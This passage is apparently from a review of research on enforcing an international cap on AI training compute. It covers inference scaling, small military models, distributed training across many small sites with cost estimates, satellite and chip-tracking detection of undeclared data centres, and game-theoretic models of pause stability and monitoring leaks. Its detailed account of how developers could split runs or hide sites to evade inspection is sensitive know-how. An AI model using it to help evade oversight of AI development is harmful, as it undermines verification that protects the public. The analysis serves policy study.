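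A cap would probably still add to the shift. Today a company that expects billions of questions has good reason to pay for more training, because that makes each answer cheaper. Under a cap it would have to use more inference or accept worse answers. At 72 times the compute per answer, many customers would not pay for the better answers, so much of the lost performance would not be recovered. The shift would be largest in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity, where extra inference works best and some of the more dangerous uses are.

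A training cap would probably still reduce total danger, at least at first. Ord notes that if a model needs 100 times as much inference, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. Stolen or freely released models would also be less useful to anyone without much computing power. These limits would weaken as chips improved and developers found ways to train their models on the results of heavy inference.

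Scher and colleagues knew about this gap when they drafted the agreement. They cite inference scaling as an early sign that AI may come to depend less on large training runs, and their research restrictions also cover better inference methods. They allowed people to keep using existing models to preserve the benefits, and thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

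## Small, distributed and undeclared AI workloads

To enforce a compute cap, inspectors have to know which training runs are large and where they take place. Developers could avoid inspection by training small models, splitting a large run across many small sites, or working at an undeclared site. Training small models is redirection, because the cap allows it, while working at an undeclared site is cheating. Splitting a run is redirection if the agreement limits only the size of each site, but cheating if it also limits the run's total compute.

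### Small models with military uses

American policy assumes that the danger from AI grows with the compute used to train it. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that this is wrong, because many useful military systems are small and do a single task. Ukraine's forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models, and run them on computers about a fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200 chip. Gupta and Reddie also cite Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a model to spot radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. The draft agreement of November 2025 begins monitoring when training reaches 10²² FLOP. By the usual approximation for language models, a model with 10 million parameters would reach that threshold only after processing about 170 trillion tokens, over ten times as many as DeepSeek's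 V3.

They are right that a compute cap would not stop such systems. This is a weaker objection to the draft agreement, which aims to prevent superintelligence and deliberately leaves small models alone. The examples also don't show that a cap pushes militaries toward small models, since militaries adopted them without one. A drone may have to carry its own computer, which is reason enough to keep the model small. A cap might lead a military to move some engineers from large models to small ones, but small models are a poor substitute in work that needs broad knowledge.

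*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view and proposes monitoring the compute that countries use for military AI. Its hypothesis is that compute tracks certain risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally. That may be true of large military systems, but the Ukrainian models are evidence against it as a general rule.

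Gupta and Reddie would judge a system by its intended use and by what it can immediately do. Government testers would measure this on particular tasks, such as recognising targets in poor images or writing working cyberattacks. If a dangerous task needed only mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would tighten its thresholds. Basing thresholds on these tests would give export controls a firmer basis. In January 2025 the department issued a rule on the worldwide spread of chips and models, and within four months it announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying it burdened industry and diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie think such reversals are easy when nobody has defined the harm that a threshold is supposed to prevent. But their tests would be hard to build into a treaty, because militaries are unlikely to hand their targeting software to a rival's testers.

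### One training run across many sites

The draft agreement requires governments to register and monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a hundred such clusters could reach it in a week if they worked together with no loss of efficiency.

Until recently the loss would have been enormous, because internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre. Newer methods of distributed training reduce the data exchanged between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites average their results. Even without a cap, companies have reasons to develop these methods. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a study of 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, that could train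 one model together to get around the limits of local power grids. A cap would add a reason to use many small sites instead, much as the 1930 exemption for small warships gave Japan a reason to build torpedo boats.

The draft already prohibited this, since it counted chips working together over a network as one cluster. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the ban might be unenforceable, because the owner of a small site could simply deny that it was part of anything larger. Rahman, who works at MIRI, therefore built a simulator to estimate how far a distributed run could get. It starts with the total number of operations and makes two deductions:

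useful compute = total compute × η

quality-adjusted compute = useful compute × χ

Both η and χ lie between 0 and 1. η covers the losses from splitting up the work, which arise mainly because the copies of the model at different sites learn different things and averaging them is imperfect. χ covers the loss from limited memory, since a small site can't hold a very large model and the developer has to train a smaller one on more data than is efficient. Rahman took the size of these losses from published experiments. He assumed that the sites had ordinary internet connections, that no site had more computing power than 16 H100s, and that training could last up to two years.

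| Useful compute | Sites | Cost of hardware | Efficient single-site run that gives an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 4,700 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The two sites in the first row slightly overshoot their target. In the second row η is 0.37, so the sites would perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to do the work of 10²⁵ in one place. The memory loss then removes more than another third. Rahman estimates that such a run costs about three times as much as an ordinary one. A company could afford to exceed the limit in the draft's ban or the EU's threshold this way, but exceeding California's threshold of 10²⁶ would cost billions and produce a much worse model than one would expect from the FLOP figure.

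### MIRI's memory limit

In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit to its draft. Governments would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, however slow its chips are. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so the original limit alone would have let an unregistered site hold a larger model than MIRI intended. The Commerce Department made a similar fix in 2023, when it added performance density to its chip rule.

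Under the new limit, a developer would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. MIRI announced that the change "nearly doubles the cost", but Rahman's full report, published the next month, puts the increase at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The change seems to add nothing to the cost of a run just large enough to break the draft's own ban, because the cheapest arrangement the simulator found for 10²⁴ FLOP already met the memory limit.

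*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures of memory and connection speed are too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a pause, and are better suited to secondary checks. But the memory measure it considers is how fast a system moves data in and out of memory, which is much harder to measure than total memory.

Rahman's results are least certain for the largest runs. The largest published run that used these methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about half the draft's limit but only a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Most of the estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the simulator extrapolates to as many as 250 times that many. More cautious assumptions about one of the methods roughly halve the quality-adjusted compute of a run with 2,000 sites. Rahman also assumes that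 the developer never runs out of fresh training data. But the methods are still improving, and he finds that even six months of training would be enough to pass the thresholds. There is therefore good evidence that distributed training can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, but much weaker evidence that it could produce a model near the state of the art.

MIRI argues that a secret network would need technicians at tens of thousands of sites, and that somebody would report it. The argument is persuasive for the biggest runs but not for smaller ones, which need a few dozen sites or as few as two. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to work well against private groups but poorly against governments. He would combine them with a chip registry and short-notice inspections, both of which he rates moderately effective against governments.

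### Finding undeclared sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from doing prohibited work, tracking new chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. (A GPU is the most common kind of AI chip.) Governments could track new chips fairly easily, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Finding undeclared chips is the hardest job, and it gets harder as better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model.

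Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s or more, which draw about 10 megawatts or more and need distinctive cooling equipment. Their figure rests on a single test, in which a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that searchers could miss an even larger site if its owner tried to hide it.

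At the speed given earlier, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day. The draft's registration threshold of 16 H100s is also 625 times smaller than the 10,000 at which satellites become reliable, so governments couldn't enforce it by looking for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on the chips themselves, but Epoch AI has traced only 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Governments could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million might remain unaccounted for.

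For rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six main methods:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been doing | Unsolved engineering problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Work that differs from what the owner declared | The strongest versions need new hardware |
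| Power meters and similar sensors | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Unsolved technical problems; inspectors need their own trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations of any kind | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Other countries may not be able to check the evidence |

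Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually provide separate evidence, but they expect that developers could evade the three technical ones until research advances. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Inspectors could visit sites now, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that visits are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A secret project also needs researchers, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate ways to check that researchers obey limits on research, including some aimed at covert projects.

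Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

*Mechanisms to Verify* warns that inspections become much more difficult where AI data centres are on military bases. A government would have to let its rival's inspectors into places it keeps secret for other reasons. Russia refused to do this at its bomber bases when it negotiated New START. But exempting military sites would encourage governments to move AI work to the places outsiders are least able to see.

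### The time left to respond

Even if monitoring works, a government needs time to act on what it finds. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that this time gets shorter during a pause in AI development. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI, but their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months.

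If the follower secretly resumes work, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's. It has less to learn from the leader as it catches up, so if it resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to close a six-month gap. If it resumed later, it would have more chips and need less time. The extra chips, like stored warheads under New START, are legal but allow a faster breakout.

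Gan then asks when cheating would pay. In the model's arbitrary units, a country gets 2.5 if both sides pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other side does not respond in time. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If monitoring would expose a secret programme m times a month on average, the chance of exposing it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if:

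m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w ≈ 0.383 / w

Each country loses 27m units to monitoring. It gains 1.5 units from cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the other side has at least 6.9 months to respond.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Can cooperation hold? |
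|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which deterrence would cost more than cooperation is worth. Changing one assumption at a time moves that date a long way:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
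| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader could also break out faster as its compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

Safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan assumes that this research cuts the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of cooperating and makes cheating less tempting. The model stops applying at 31.8, where the planned three-year pause would end before the follower could catch up.

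The exact months mean little, because Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and to control of AI, and the follower's six-month deficit and 12-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project. In the main case, findings are always true and public, the leader can restart immediately, and the leader's own secret advance would take 12 months to become decisive however many chips it had. In the model, a follower wins by overtaking the paused leader, although in Gan's simulation the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after the pause ends.

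The general result is more robust, because the response time shrinks in every variant where there is any to begin with. But it depends on compute continuing to grow. Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on chip production among the MIRI draft's measures, and such caps would slow the loss of response time. The model's minimum level of monitoring also provides only weak deterrence, because the other side discovers a secret advance in time in only 32 per cent of cases. A government that feared a catastrophe would want a higher chance of timely discovery, and requiring one would make cooperation end sooner.

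### When monitoring reveals too much

Gan's monitoring cost counts the resources used for monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring exposes. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that exposing secrets can leave fewer agreements that both sides would accept, even as monitoring technology improves. Daley imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, a monitor might look at how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same information could show how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its military. AI increases the risk of exposure because it can combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, job advertisements and published research.

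A government that fears spying will release less data, which makes its rival less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Scher and colleagues also list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft.

Governments have sometimes escaped this cycle, as when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their missiles under START I. Daley wants monitoring systems that show whether a run followed the rules, reveal as little else as possible, and let the inspected country check what they collected. He considers it still conjecture whether such systems would work against a determined government. If they don't, Gan's dates are probably too late, because doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to rule out cooperation from the start.

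Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term. A large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. He does not expect this to last, partly because inference can add new abilities without another training run. He also proposes using compute only to give warning, so an outdated threshold would do less harm than it would in a cap. But the warning has to come during training, because an inspector who finds a model after the developer has finished and copied it is too late to stop it.
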